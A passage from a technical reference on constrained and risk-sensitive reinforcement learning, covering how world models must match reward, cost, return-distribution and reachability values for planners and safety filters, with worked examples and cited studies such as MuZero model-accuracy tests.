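$$v_c^{\,\pi} = \frac{u_1 - u_2}{\lambda_2 - \lambda_1}, \qquad v_r^{\,\pi} = u_1 + \lambda_1 v_c^{\,\pi}$$

The model's values obey the same equations, so a model that matches $u_1$ and $u_2$ also matches the reward value and the cost value.

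For $k$ costs, the developer needs $k+1$ linearly independent weightings of the reward and costs. With two costs, the multiplier pairs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) work. The pairs (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) determine only the sum of the two cost values. A model could then predict spills in place of collisions without changing any matched value, and a separate budget for collisions would be meaningless.

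The two multipliers should also be far apart. If each penalised value is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the cost value can be off by up to $2\varepsilon / |\lambda_2 - \lambda_1|$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this error can reach 0.2 for multipliers of 0.5 and 0.6, which is four times the budget for the two roads, but only 0.02 for multipliers of 0 and 1. Training separate predictions of the reward value and the cost value avoids the division and seems the better choice when possible.

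### Multipliers that move

Many Lagrangian methods adjust the multiplier during training, raising it when the policy's cost exceeds the budget and lowering it when the cost is below the budget. Training a model on the penalised reward throughout this process might cover enough different multipliers to determine the cost.

That hope is only partly justified. The subtraction above requires two multipliers for the same policy, but the policy usually changes along with the multiplier. As training converges, recent multipliers also get closer together, which is when small errors matter most. And a loss that uses only the current multiplier doesn't require the model to stay correct for earlier ones. To rely on this variety, a developer would have to keep several well-separated multipliers and evaluate each policy under all of them.

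The faulty model with a reward of 0.91 and no flood can mislead the planner when the multiplier changes. If the multiplier rises from 0.5 to 1, the true penalised value of the short road falls to 0.82, so the robot should switch to the long road, worth 0.9. In the model the short road is still worth 0.91, because raising the multiplier has no effect on a predicted cost of zero. If the algorithm measures the cost in the real environment, it will keep raising the multiplier, and the planner will keep choosing the short road.

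Even with a perfect model, a fixed multiplier may not produce the right policy. On the two roads, the short road is strictly better for any multiplier below 5/9, and the long road for any above it. At 5/9 all mixtures have the same penalised value, so maximising it does not favour 28% over any other mixture. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give an example in which no linear combination of the rewards induces the desired policy. They conclude that neither regularised nor classical primal-dual methods, which adjust the policy and the multipliers in turn, solve every constrained problem.

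Their remedy is to make the multiplier part of the state. The policy takes the current multiplier as an input, and the multiplier keeps changing while the policy runs. They prove that this procedure samples actions from the optimal policy. In the two-road example, a robot that makes many deliveries would presumably alternate between the roads as the multiplier crosses 5/9 in each direction. A world model for such a policy has to support planning at every multiplier that may come up. Matching the reward and cost values separately makes this possible without a new training target for each multiplier.

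The same holds for several objectives. Suppose an operator values speed and low energy use, and has budgets for collisions and spills. The model then has to match four value functions per policy, or four linearly independent weightings of them. If it does, every other weighting is also correct, so the operator can change the weights, or turn energy use from an objective into a constraint, without retraining the model. If the weighting of speed and energy were fixed, a model trained only on their weighted sum, rather than on each separately, would be enough, but the operator could not make these changes without retraining it.

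### From cost errors to a tighter budget

No trained model matches the cost values exactly, so the developer needs to know how far off they can be. Let $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}^c_\pi$ be the model's Bellman update for the cost. Let $\varepsilon_c$ be the largest error, over all states, when it is applied once to the true cost value:

$$\varepsilon_c = \left\| \tilde{\mathcal{T}}^c_\pi v_c^{\,\pi} - v_c^{\,\pi} \right\|$$

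where the double bars stand for the largest absolute value over states. The model's own cost value is unchanged by its own update. Adding and subtracting $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}^c_\pi v_c^{\,\pi}$ therefore gives

$$\left\| \tilde v_c^{\,\pi} - v_c^{\,\pi} \right\| \le \left\| \tilde{\mathcal{T}}^c_\pi \tilde v_c^{\,\pi} - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}^c_\pi v_c^{\,\pi} \right\| + \varepsilon_c \le \gamma \left\| \tilde v_c^{\,\pi} - v_c^{\,\pi} \right\| + \varepsilon_c$$

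The second step holds because an update multiplies any difference between two functions by at most $\gamma$. Rearranging,

$$\left\| \tilde v_c^{\,\pi} - v_c^{\,\pi} \right\| \le \frac{\varepsilon_c}{1 - \gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step can become an error of 1.0 in the cost value. For example, if a machine leaks oil at a cost of 0.01 in every step and the model predicts no leak, the true cost value is 1.0 and the model's is 0. The error is usually smaller because it equals the discounted sum of the one-step errors in the states that the policy visits in the model, and some of these errors may cancel or fall in states that the policy rarely visits.

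Measuring $\varepsilon_c$ raises a practical problem, since nobody knows the true cost value. Grimm and colleagues have a result for reward (Proposition 6) whose proof works unchanged for cost. For any estimate $v$ of the cost value, $k$ updates in the model and $n$ updates in the environment,

$$\left\| v_c^{\,\pi} - (\tilde{\mathcal{T}}^c_\pi)^k v_c^{\,\pi} \right\| \le (\gamma^k + \gamma^n) \left\| v_c^{\,\pi} - v \right\| + \left\| (\mathcal{T}^c_\pi)^n v - (\tilde{\mathcal{T}}^c_\pi)^k v \right\|$$

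The last term compares the model with the environment on a known function, so a developer can estimate it from data. The first term accounts for the error from using an estimate. Dividing by $1 - \gamma^k$ gives a bound on the cost-value error. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and single updates, the bound multiplies the error of the estimate by 198. With 50 updates on each side, the factor is only about 3, but the comparison over 50 steps is harder to estimate and gives the model's errors more time to build up.

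Suppose the developer has a bound $\delta_c$ on the cost-value error of every policy that the planner considers. The planner should then use the budget $\xi - \delta_c$ in the model. Any policy that it accepts has a true cost value of at most

$$(\xi - \delta_c) + \delta_c = \xi$$

so it is feasible in the environment. The margin costs some reward. The model accepts every policy whose true cost value is at most $\xi - 2\delta_c$, so if reward values are off by at most $\delta_r$, the planner's choice earns at least the best reward available under that smaller budget, minus $2\delta_r$. On the two roads, with $\delta_c = 0.02$ and exact reward values, the planner would use a budget of 0.03 and be sure of about 0.906, compared with 0.928 for a perfect model.

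This works only if the error is small compared with the budget. For a budget of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.99, the worst-case bound uses up the whole budget once the one-step error reaches 0.0005. With an error of 0.01, the tightened budget is −0.95, which no policy can meet. The developer then has to improve the model or find a less pessimistic bound, such as one based on the states that the policies visit.

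### Keeping hazardous states apart

A model with an encoder can discard information about a hazard before it makes a prediction. If the encoder gives a flooded road and a clear road the same latent, anything the model computes from that latent will be the same for both roads. Bisimulation is a common criterion for deciding which states an encoder may merge. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same immediate rewards and the same transition probabilities into groups of bisimilar states. This criterion does not include cost, so a flooded ending and a clear ending, both worth 0, count as the same state.

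Trained encoders usually rely on a graded version, the bisimulation metric. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, state the form for a fixed policy:

$$d(s_i, s_j) = c_R \left| r_i - r_j \right| + c_T\, W_1(d)(P_i, P_j)$$

Here $r_i$ is the expected immediate reward in state $s_i$, and $P_i$ is the distribution of the next state. $W_1(d)$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The encoder learns to place states at these distances from each other in the latent space.

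Liang and colleagues study tasks where reward is rare, and they quote a bound that explains why these tasks are difficult. The largest distance between any two states is at most $c_R/(1 - c_T)$ times the largest difference in immediate reward. If all rewards are equal, all distances are 0 and the latent space collapses to a point. Any part of the environment where immediate and future rewards never differ would also collapse to a point, however much the costs differ there.

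Their remedy replaces the observed rewards with random draws from a reward predictor that always keeps some variance. This guarantees a positive expected spread, and it helped exploration in their tests on simulated robot manipulation and mazes. It does not remedy lost hazards, because the guaranteed spread comes from the predictor's noise, which need not separate a flooded road from a clear one any more than it separates two clear roads.

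A cost term addresses the problem directly (an adaptation, not a proposal from the paper):

$$d(s_i, s_j) = \left| r_i - r_j \right| + \left| c_i - c_j \right| + \gamma\, W_1(d)(P_i, P_j)$$

The flooded and clear endings are now at a distance of at least 1. The usual argument for reward also shows that the reward values of two states differ by at most $d$, and so do their cost values. The two absolute values have to remain separate because a metric built on the penalised reward $r - \lambda c$ would again allow cancellation. For example, with $\lambda = 0.5$, a state with reward 0.5 and cost 1 could merge with a state that has neither. If there are several costs, each needs its own term.

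Merging states that are only roughly alike has the same problem. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2016) analyses four criteria for merging such states. Under one of them, merged states have optimal action values within $\varepsilon$ of each other, and the best policy for the merged problem loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ in reward value. None of the four criteria includes constraint costs, so even zero loss in reward value puts no limit on the policy's cost.

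The cost a planner predicts then depends on how the merged state gets its cost. Abel and colleagues give a merged state the weighted average of its members' rewards. Suppose a developer does the same for costs, weighting states by how often they appear in the data, and merges all the endings of both roads. If 10% of the recorded runs took the short road, 2% of the endings were floods. Both roads then have a predicted cost value of $0.9 \times 0.02 = 0.018$, which is within the budget, and the planner always takes the short road. If half of the runs had taken the short road, both roads would have a predicted cost value of 0.09 and neither would be feasible, even though the short road would be no more dangerous.

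### When averaging costs is safe

Averaging is harmless when the merged states have nearly the same cost. Saldi proves this for problems with a continuous state space. He divides the space into small cells and averages the objective, the constraint functions and the transition probabilities within each cell. Earlier work of this kind had shown that the best achievable value in the finite model approaches that of the original problem. As Saldi points out, this does not establish that the finite model's policy is feasible in the original problem.

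His theorem does, also by tightening the budget. For any tolerance, one can choose a margin small enough and a grid fine enough that the optimal policy for the finite model with the tightened budget is feasible in the original problem and within the tolerance of the optimum. The theorem requires the state and action spaces to be compact, which for ordinary coordinates means closed and bounded. The constraint functions must be continuous, so that a small change in the state or action changes the immediate cost only slightly. Transition probabilities must also change continuously, in a strong sense that noise with a continuous density can provide. For explicit error rates, Saldi also assumes that the objective and constraint functions are Lipschitz in the state, meaning that they change by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between two states.

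Finally, some policy must meet every constraint with room to spare. The loss from tightening the budget is at most proportional to the margin, with a constant that grows as this room shrinks. A budget of zero fails the condition because costs in this setting are never negative, so no policy can get below zero.

The continuity condition excludes the most natural safety cost, which is 1 in a collision and 0 everywhere else. A cell that straddles the boundary would average the two values. An engineer can replace the jump with a ramp that is 1 at contact and falls steadily to 0 at half a metre from the obstacle. The ramp is never below the original cost, so a policy that stays within a budget for the ramp also stays within the same budget for collisions. However, the robot stays farther from obstacles than it needs to. A narrower ramp reduces this extra distance but requires smaller cells.

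## Fitting the requirement to the kind of constraint

Matching expected cost is enough only when the constraint limits expected cost. Suppose a robot can take one of two routes. The first has a 1% chance of a cost of 10 and otherwise has no cost, while the second always has a cost of 0.1. Both have an expected cost of 0.1. If the total cost may exceed 1 in at most 0.5% of runs, only the second route meets the limit. A model that predicts a cost of 0.1 on every run of either route gets both expected costs right but wrongly predicts that the first route meets the limit.

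| | 1% chance of 10 | Certain 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of exceeding 1 | 1% | 0 |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of runs | 2 | 0.1 |
| Can the cost ever exceed 1? | Yes | No |

Designers write constraints on all four quantities. The third is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst runs, such as the worst 5%. Unlike the probability of a violation, it depends on how bad the violation is. If the rare cost were 1,000 instead of 10, the probability of exceeding 1 would still be 1%, but the average of the worst 5% would rise from 2 to 200. The last row is the strictest constraint, under which the system must never enter a failure set. Here, that set is the states in which the total cost is above 1. Wachi and colleagues note that constraints that must hold with certainty usually give more safety and less reward.

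Policies trained on expected cost can have the same problem as the first route. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such a policy can meet its budget on average and still violate it often, because of rare, very costly runs. They constrain a quantile of the total cost instead. If the 99% quantile is within the budget, at least 99% of runs are too.

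### A model that is right on average

In *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023) asked whether the planning guarantee for value-equivalent models still holds when the planner cares about risk. They study the return, the discounted sum of rewards in a single run. The reward value is the average return.

Their first example has one state, two actions and a discount factor of 1/2. Always choosing action $a$ gives a return of 0. Always choosing action $b$ gives a return spread evenly over $[-2, 2]$, as happens when each step's reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability. In the model, both actions always give a reward of 0. Every policy has a value of 0 in both the environment and the model, so the model is properly value equivalent.

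Now suppose the planner maximises the mean return minus $\lambda$ times its variance. The variance of $b$'s return is 4/3, so in the environment $b$ scores $-4\lambda/3$ and $a$ scores 0. In the model the two actions tie, and the planner may pick either. If $b$'s reward were 0.01 higher per step, a planner using the model would choose $b$, although $a$ would still be better in the environment for any $\lambda$ above 0.015.

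Kastner and colleagues then prove that this problem affects every risk measure that depends on more than the mean. Any such measure gives different scores to some pair of return distributions with the same mean. In an environment with one state, two actions and a discount factor of 0, each action's reward can follow one of these distributions. A model that replaces both rewards with their common mean preserves every policy's value, so it is properly value equivalent, but the action with the worse score is optimal in it. Only increasing functions of the mean are therefore safe for every such model, and maximising one of them is the same as maximising the mean.

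They also give a lower bound on how much a planner can lose. For CVaR at level $\tau$, the average of the lowest share $\tau$ of returns, some environment and properly value-equivalent model have a loss of at least

$$\frac{(1-\tau)\,R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

from every state, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. In the one-state example this is $2(1-\tau)$, or 1.9 for the worst 5% of runs and 0 when $\tau = 1$, which is the plain mean.

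The printed bound covers a wider family of risk measures with two parameters, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. The text defines them by a condition on the weight at quantile $\varepsilon$, but the proof uses the weight at $1-\varepsilon$. The formula above follows the proof and sets $\delta = 0$. With $\delta = 1$, the printed bound gives a positive loss even for the plain mean, which cannot be right. The proof also relies on the evenly spread return, which a one-state example cannot produce at discount factors above 1/2, so the proof doesn't establish the bound for the long horizons common in practice.

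### Matching the distribution of returns

The natural repair is to match the whole distribution of the return. Let $\eta_\pi(s)$ be that distribution under policy $\pi$ from state $s$. Kastner and colleagues call a model properly distribution equivalent for a set of policies $\Pi$ if

$$\tilde\eta_\pi = \eta_\pi \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi$$

If this holds for all stationary policies, any policy that is optimal for a risk measure in the model is also optimal for that measure in the environment, by the same reasoning as for reward values.

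For some risk measures, a policy that remembers its history can do better than every stationary policy. Kastner and colleagues prove a weaker result for this case. If one stationary policy is at least as good as another from every state in the model, the same is true in the environment.

The larger difficulty is that nobody can store or learn an arbitrary distribution exactly. A program has to approximate each one with a fixed family, such as a list of quantiles, and a Bellman update usually produces a distribution outside that family. Kastner and colleagues therefore describe distribution equivalence as intractable and offer a practical version in which the developer chooses a few statistics $\psi_1, \dots, \psi_m$ of the return and requires

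$$\psi_i(\tilde\eta_\pi) = \psi_i(\eta_\pi) \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } i = 1, \dots, m$$

If the mean is the only statistic, this reduces to proper value equivalence. They prove that the model supports optimal planning for any risk measure that is a weighted sum of the chosen statistics plus a constant. The proof only requires that equal statistics imply equal risk, so it also covers other functions of the statistics. For example, the variance is the second moment (the average squared return) minus the square of the mean, so a model that matches the first two moments supports the mean-minus-variance planner above.

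### Tests in grid worlds and option trading

Kastner and colleagues first tested the idea in three small grid worlds. One was a four-room grid in which the agent slips in a random direction 20% of the time. Some squares give a small reward if the agent moves as intended and a large penalty if it slips. The average reward on these squares is slightly positive, so a planner that maximises average reward routes the agent through them, while a risk-averse planner routes it around them. The other two were a walk along a windy cliff and a frozen lake with holes. In both, the agent gets 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling, and often moves in a direction it did not choose.

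For each grid world, the researchers trained one model by maximum likelihood, one to be properly value equivalent, and one to match the first two moments of the return for 1,000 randomly chosen policies. They planned for CVaR in each model, repeated the training with 20 random seeds, and ran the resulting policies 1,000 times per model. In all three worlds, policies planned with the two-moment model had a better average return over the worst half of runs than those planned with the value-equivalent model. This is a mild test, though, because the worst half includes many ordinary runs.

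The second experiment was about when to exercise a stock option. The researchers added a model to Lim and Malik's model-free, risk-sensitive algorithm. They trained on only 10,000 interactions with simulated prices and tested on real prices of 10 Dow stocks from 2016 to 2019, using 10 CVaR levels and 10 random seeds. A model trained to match return statistics improved the algorithm at every level below about 0.8. A value-equivalent model trained on the same amount of data performed poorly at the low levels, where the planner gives the most weight to bad outcomes. The statistic-matching model also beat a maximum-likelihood model, and its lead grew as the number of irrelevant input dimensions rose from 2 to 6.

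These results support the approach, but the theory doesn't fully explain them. In general, no finite list of moments determines CVaR, so the theorem does not cover a two-moment model used to plan for CVaR. Kastner and colleagues list risk measures outside the theorem as an open problem, along with the effect of training on a random subset of policies. The option-trading loss compares one real next state with one predicted next state. In the warehouse example, this form of loss favoured a model with too little randomness, and such a model tends to understate risk.

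### From risky rewards to risky costs

The paper concerns risk in the reward's return, with no separate cost or budget. Matching that return more closely does not necessarily help a model predict a hazard. In the two-roads example, the short road gives a return of exactly 1 whether or not the run ends in a flood. The model that never predicts a flood therefore has the right distribution of returns for every policy but is still wrong about the cost.

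Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, had already drawn this distinction. They found that a policy that heads for dangerous states as fast as possible need not have a more variable return than one that heads for the goal as fast as possible, so low variance in the return is not evidence of a low probability of failure.

The definitions carry over if they are applied to the total cost instead, which is an extension of the paper. If the model matches the environment's reward value and distribution of total discounted cost for every policy, then any limit that depends only on this distribution, such as a quantile or CVaR limit, holds in the model exactly when it holds in the environment. The constrained optimum is therefore the same in both, as it is with expected costs.

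Matching only the mean and variance of the cost is less reliable. Suppose one action has a cost of 10 with probability 1/100, and another has a cost of 20 with probability 1/600 and 5 with probability 1/75. Otherwise, both have a cost of zero. Both costs have a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.99. But only the second can exceed 15, and the worst 1% of runs average 10 for the first and 7.5 for the second. Gao and colleagues make a related criticism of an earlier method that fits a normal distribution to the total cost. In their data, a distribution designed for extreme values fitted the tail better.

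A developer with one particular limit can avoid matching the whole distribution by adding the cost so far to the state. For the two routes at the start of this section, the state would record the running total, and the robot would incur a new cost of 1 at the end of the run if the total was above 1. The expected value of this new cost is the probability of exceeding 1, so matching expected costs on the larger state is enough. With discounting, Wachi and colleagues track the remaining budget, which starts at $\xi$. Each step subtracts the immediate cost and then divides by $\gamma$. The total stays within the budget if the remainder never goes below zero.

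CVaR needs a little more, because a standard formula writes it as

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_w \left\{ w + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max(C - w,\, 0)\right] \right\}$$

where $C$ is the total cost and $\alpha$ is the share of worst runs. The model has to predict the expected excess over each threshold $w$ that might give the minimum. For the gamble with a 1% chance of 10 and $\alpha = 0.05$, the minimum is at $w = 0$, which gives $0.1/0.05 = 2$, as in the table.

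### The probability of ever failing

Many safety constraints limit the probability that a failure ever happens, regardless of how costly it is. Geibel and Wysotzki show that this probability can be written as an expected cost. In their setting, a run ends when it reaches an error state. They add one more state after the end and assign a cost of 1 to moving there from an error state. A run's total cost is then 1 if it failed and 0 otherwise, so the expected total is the probability of failure. The discount factor for this cost has to be 1, even if the reward's discount factor is lower.

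If the system can continue after a failure, the state has to record that one has happened. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) does this with a flag $b$ that starts at 1 in a safe state and follows the rule

$$b_{k+1} = b_k \times \mathbb{1}[s_{k+1} \text{ is safe}]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the next state is safe and 0 otherwise. Once the flag drops to 0, it stays there. A designer can charge a cost of 1 when it drops. If the planner computes the flag from the predicted states, a model can no longer get away with charging 0.18 at the junction and never predicting a flood.

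Without the flag, a designer would have to count every visit to an unsafe state. Wachi and colleagues prove that the expected number of visits is at least the probability of failure, so limiting the former also limits the latter, but may be too strict. For example, if a robot enters a forbidden zone in 1% of runs and stays there for 20 steps, the expected number of visits is 0.2. A model that matches this number could instead predict a single visit in 20% of runs, which makes the probability of failure 20 times too high. If the true and predicted behavior were swapped, the model would understate the probability by the same factor.

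The flag also changes which policies matter. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) shows that an optimal policy under a limit on the failure probability can be a mixture of two deterministic policies that take the flag as an input. Such a policy can act differently after a failure, so the model must also be accurate for that behaviour.

Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, simulated a delivery robot that had to reach its target safely with probability 0.6 while keeping its control effort low. The standard policy sometimes gave up on the delivery, because a failed trip can take little effort. Their alternative counts only the effort spent on successful trips, and reduced their average effort from 21.8 to 19.7 over 1,000 simulations. For this version, the planner's state must include the effort so far as well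 as the record of failure. A model for this planner therefore has to predict which trips fail and how much effort the others take, not just the expected effort over all trips.

Removing the discount also weakens the one-step test for a model. Suppose an action really leads to failure with probability 0.2, but in the model it keeps the robot in place forever. Applying one update in the model to the true failure probability returns the same 0.2, so the model passes the test even though the robot never fails in it. With a discount factor of 0.95, the update would return 0.19 and reveal the error.

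A developer can avoid this by matching the probability of failing within each number of steps up to some horizon $N$. If each one-step update is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the probability of failing within $N$ steps is off by at most $N\varepsilon$. If the limit is a 1% chance of failure within 1,000 steps, a one-step error of only 0.00001 makes this bound as large as the limit.

### Failures in the distant future

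Discounting gives distant failures little weight, though most training methods for world models already use a discount. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a certain failure 100 steps away has a cost value of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006. That is within a budget of 0.05, as is the cost value of any certain failure at least 59 steps away. A model that left out the failure at 100 steps would have a cost-value error of only about 0.006.

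Discounting can also rank policies in the wrong order. A policy that has a 1% chance of failing on the next step and is safe afterwards has a discounted cost of 0.0095. A policy that is certain to fail at step 100 has a lower discounted cost. A planner that minimises discounted cost will therefore choose a certain failure over a small immediate risk if the failure comes late enough.

These numbers make sense if each step has a 5% chance of ending the run for some unrelated reason, because 0.006 is then the probability that the run lasts long enough to fail. If runs don't end that way, the developer should choose the discount factor based on how long the limit has to hold. With a discount factor of 0.999, the same failure has a cost value of about 0.90.

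### The worst moment of a run

Engineers who want a system never to enter a failure set often use reachability analysis, which doesn't add up costs at all. It starts from a margin $\ell(s)$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, that is negative inside the failure set. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give the value for a system that moves from $s$ to $f(s,a)$ without randomness:

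$$V(s) = \min\left\{ \ell(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a)) \right\}$$

This is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it acts as safely as possible. If this margin is negative, the system will fail whatever it does.

A model can match a sum of margins and still get the smallest one wrong. Suppose a robot's margins over three steps are 1, −0.5 and 1, and a model predicts 0.5 each time. Both add up to 1.5, but the real robot collides and the predicted one does not. The reachability value therefore needs a matching condition of its own (derived here from the equation above). If the margins are right, one update in the model gives the true $V$ when

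$$\max_a V(\tilde f(s,a)) = \max_a V(f(s,a))$$

in every state where either side is below $\ell(s)$. Elsewhere the current margin is the smaller number, and the prediction makes no difference. A safety filter that compares individual actions needs the next value to be right for each of them.

For models with random transitions, Nakamura and colleagues replace the next value with its average. The sign of $V$ then no longer shows whether failure is possible. If an action leads to a value of 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, the average is 0.8, and the action looks safe despite a 10% chance of failure. They mention CVaR or the worst of several sampled next states as more cautious alternatives. Taking the worst of 10 samples would still miss this failure about 35% of the time.

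If the system must never fail, the model has to get the worst possible next value right for each action. The probabilities of the outcomes matter only in whether they are zero. A model that predicts a failure probability of 0 when the true probability is 0.001 gets the expected cost almost right but wrongly implies that the constraint is met.

Reachability has the same trouble with discounting as the failure probability. Without a discount, the equation for $V$ can have several solutions, so a one-step match does not guarantee the right value. Nakamura and colleagues train with a discounted version that has only one:

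$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\left\{ \ell(s),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right] \right\}$$

(They apply it to latents; $s$ is used here for simplicity.) Suppose a robot is bound to fail in $k$ steps, with a margin of 1 until then and −1 from then on. Its discounted value is $1 - 2\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, this is positive when the failure is at least 14 steps away, so even a perfect model would class the robot as safe until 13 steps before the failure. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the model would class it as unsafe from 68 steps before.

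## Deciding which policies the model must predict correctly

Every matching condition so far applies to a chosen set of policies $\Pi$. The right set depends on whether a planner or a safety filter will use the model.

The guarantee for constrained planning requires the model to match values only for the policies that the planner might select, and the developer can keep that set small. If a warehouse robot may choose only among three driving modes, a jointly equivalent model with one cost has to match three reward values and three cost values, and it can be wrong about every other way of driving. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* also concludes that a small class of models can be enough for a restricted set of policies and functions, even if it would not be enough to simulate the environment.

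The developer of a safety filter can't restrict the set in this way, because the proposed action may come from a human operator or from software written years after the filter. Nakamura and colleagues, for example, used a single filter to check a human teleoperator and two robot policies trained by imitation. Since nobody can list such policies in advance, the model apparently has to be right about all of them, which is a much weaker requirement than being a perfect model.

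### One constant policy per action

When there are finitely many actions, each action $a$ has a constant policy that always chooses $a$. The part of Proposition 1 about policies in the 2020 paper by Grimm and colleagues states that if a model matches the updates of every function in a set $\mathcal{V}$ under these constant policies, it also matches them under every other policy.

This follows from writing the update under a policy $\pi$ as a weighted average:

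$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\, \mathcal{T}_a v(s)$$

Here $\mathcal{T}_a$ is the update under the constant policy that always takes action $a$. The update under any other policy is an average of the $\mathcal{T}_a v(s)$, weighted by the policy's action probabilities at $s$. These weights are the same in the model and the environment, so if the model's $\mathcal{T}_a v(s)$ matches the environment's for every action, the average matches too. For a robot with four actions, matching on the four constant policies is therefore enough to match on all of its infinitely many policies.

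This is consistent with the doorway example, in which a model had the right values for every deterministic policy but the wrong values for a randomised one. Proper value equivalence checks each policy only against its own value function, while Proposition 1 requires every action to be right for every function in $\mathcal{V}$. For example, the policy that goes forward from the doorway and waits in the corridor has a cost value of 0.9 at the doorway and 0 in the corridor. If the robot waits at the doorway, the average of this function at the next state is 0.9 in the environment and 0 in the model. Requiring a match on this function for both actions would have ruled the model out.

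Matching the cost value of a single mixed policy is not enough for a filter, because the model's errors about different actions can cancel. Suppose the policy that produced the data turns left or right with equal probability, and a left turn has a 20% chance of a collision while a right turn has none. A model that swaps these two probabilities still gives the policy the correct cost value, but a filter using it would block the safe right turn and allow the dangerous left turn.

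With continuous actions, such as the joint speeds of a robot arm, no finite list of constant policies is enough in general. The model has to predict correctly for every action in a range, and the developer has to rely on the network to interpolate between the actions in the data.

### How many functions a filter needs

Covering all policies therefore takes little work when there are few actions, but the number of functions can grow. The counts below were derived for this reference. They are sufficient, though not always necessary, if the limit is on expected discounted cost with $\gamma < 1$, the model's immediate costs are correct, and the model matches each function exactly in every state and for every action.

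The simplest filter checks one action and assumes that a fixed backup policy $\beta$ takes over afterwards. It accepts action $a$ in state $s$ if

$$c(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[C_\beta(S')\,|\,s,a\right] \le \xi$$

where $C_\beta$ is the cost value of the backup policy. The model has to match one function, $C_\beta$. If it does, $C_\beta$ also satisfies the model's own Bellman equation for $\beta$, so the developer can compute it inside the model.

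The task policy does not appear in this formula, so the number of functions doesn't depend on who proposes the actions.

A filter can also use the lowest cost value that any policy could achieve:

$$C^*(s) = \min_a \left\{ c(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[C^*(S')\,|\,s,a\right] \right\}$$

This again requires matching only one function. If the model matches $C^*$ for every action, then $C^*$ satisfies the model's version of the equation, which has only one solution. The same argument works for the discounted reachability value, provided that the margins are correct.

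Suppose instead that the filter simulates a known task policy $\pi$ for $H$ steps and then switches to the backup policy. Let $W_0 = C_\beta$, and let $W_j$ be the expected cost when $j$ steps of the task policy remain:

$$W_j(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[c(s,A) + \gamma\, W_{j-1}(S')\right]$$

To compute $W_H$ correctly, the model needs the right averages of up to $H$ distinct functions, $W_0, W_1, \dots, W_{H-1}$. If the task policy is the backup policy, these functions all equal $C_\beta$, so one is enough.

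The most demanding filter computes the expected cost of every possible sequence of $H$ actions, followed by the backup policy. Each way of finishing a sequence has its own cost function. With $A$ actions, there is one function when no actions remain, $A$ when one remains, $A^2$ when two remain, and so on up to $A^{H-1}$. The total is

$$1 + A + A^2 + \cdots + A^{H-1} = \frac{A^H - 1}{A - 1}$$

| What the filter checks | Functions to match | With 4 actions and 5 steps |
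|---|---|---|
| One action, then a fixed backup policy | 1 | 1 |
| One action, then the safest possible behaviour | 1 | 1 |
| $H$ steps of a known policy | up to $H$ | 5 |
| Every sequence of $H$ actions | up to $(A^H-1)/(A-1)$ | 341 |

The number of states also limits how many independent functions the model has to match. A model matches constant functions automatically, so in a world with 50 states, at most 49 other independent functions remain. A model that matches all of them for every action has the right transition probabilities. In a larger world, each added function uses capacity and data.

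Checking every sequence is often unnecessary. If the filter only has to determine whether a safe continuation exists, and can choose each action after observing the current state, it can use the lowest achievable cost with $j$ steps remaining. This requires one function for each $j$ from 0 to 4, or 5 functions instead of 341. The one-step check, however, needs four functions instead of one if there are two backup policies and two kinds of cost.

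A filter that must handle proposals from any source therefore needs its model to be correct about only one function, but the model must be correct about it for every action. A learned model is usually accurate mainly for the actions in its training data.

### Testing MuZero on unfamiliar policies

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured this effect for reward values in *What model does MuZero learn?* They trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 on a deterministic version of the game Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the discounted reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the same sequence earned in the real environment.

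The first test used the policy that had collected the data. MuZero's predictions were nearly perfect over short horizons, but the errors grew steadily up to its training horizon of 5 or 10 steps, so it had not learned a value-equivalent model even for its own policy.

Next, they tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two games. In all three, the model's error was larger for sequences that MuZero's own policy was less likely to take. The pattern seemed clearer with more training, possibly because the policy had become more deterministic.

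No sensible policy would take most of these sequences, so a developer might not care about them. He and his colleagues therefore also used models saved at one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other points. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because that test covered only 5 steps instead of 10.

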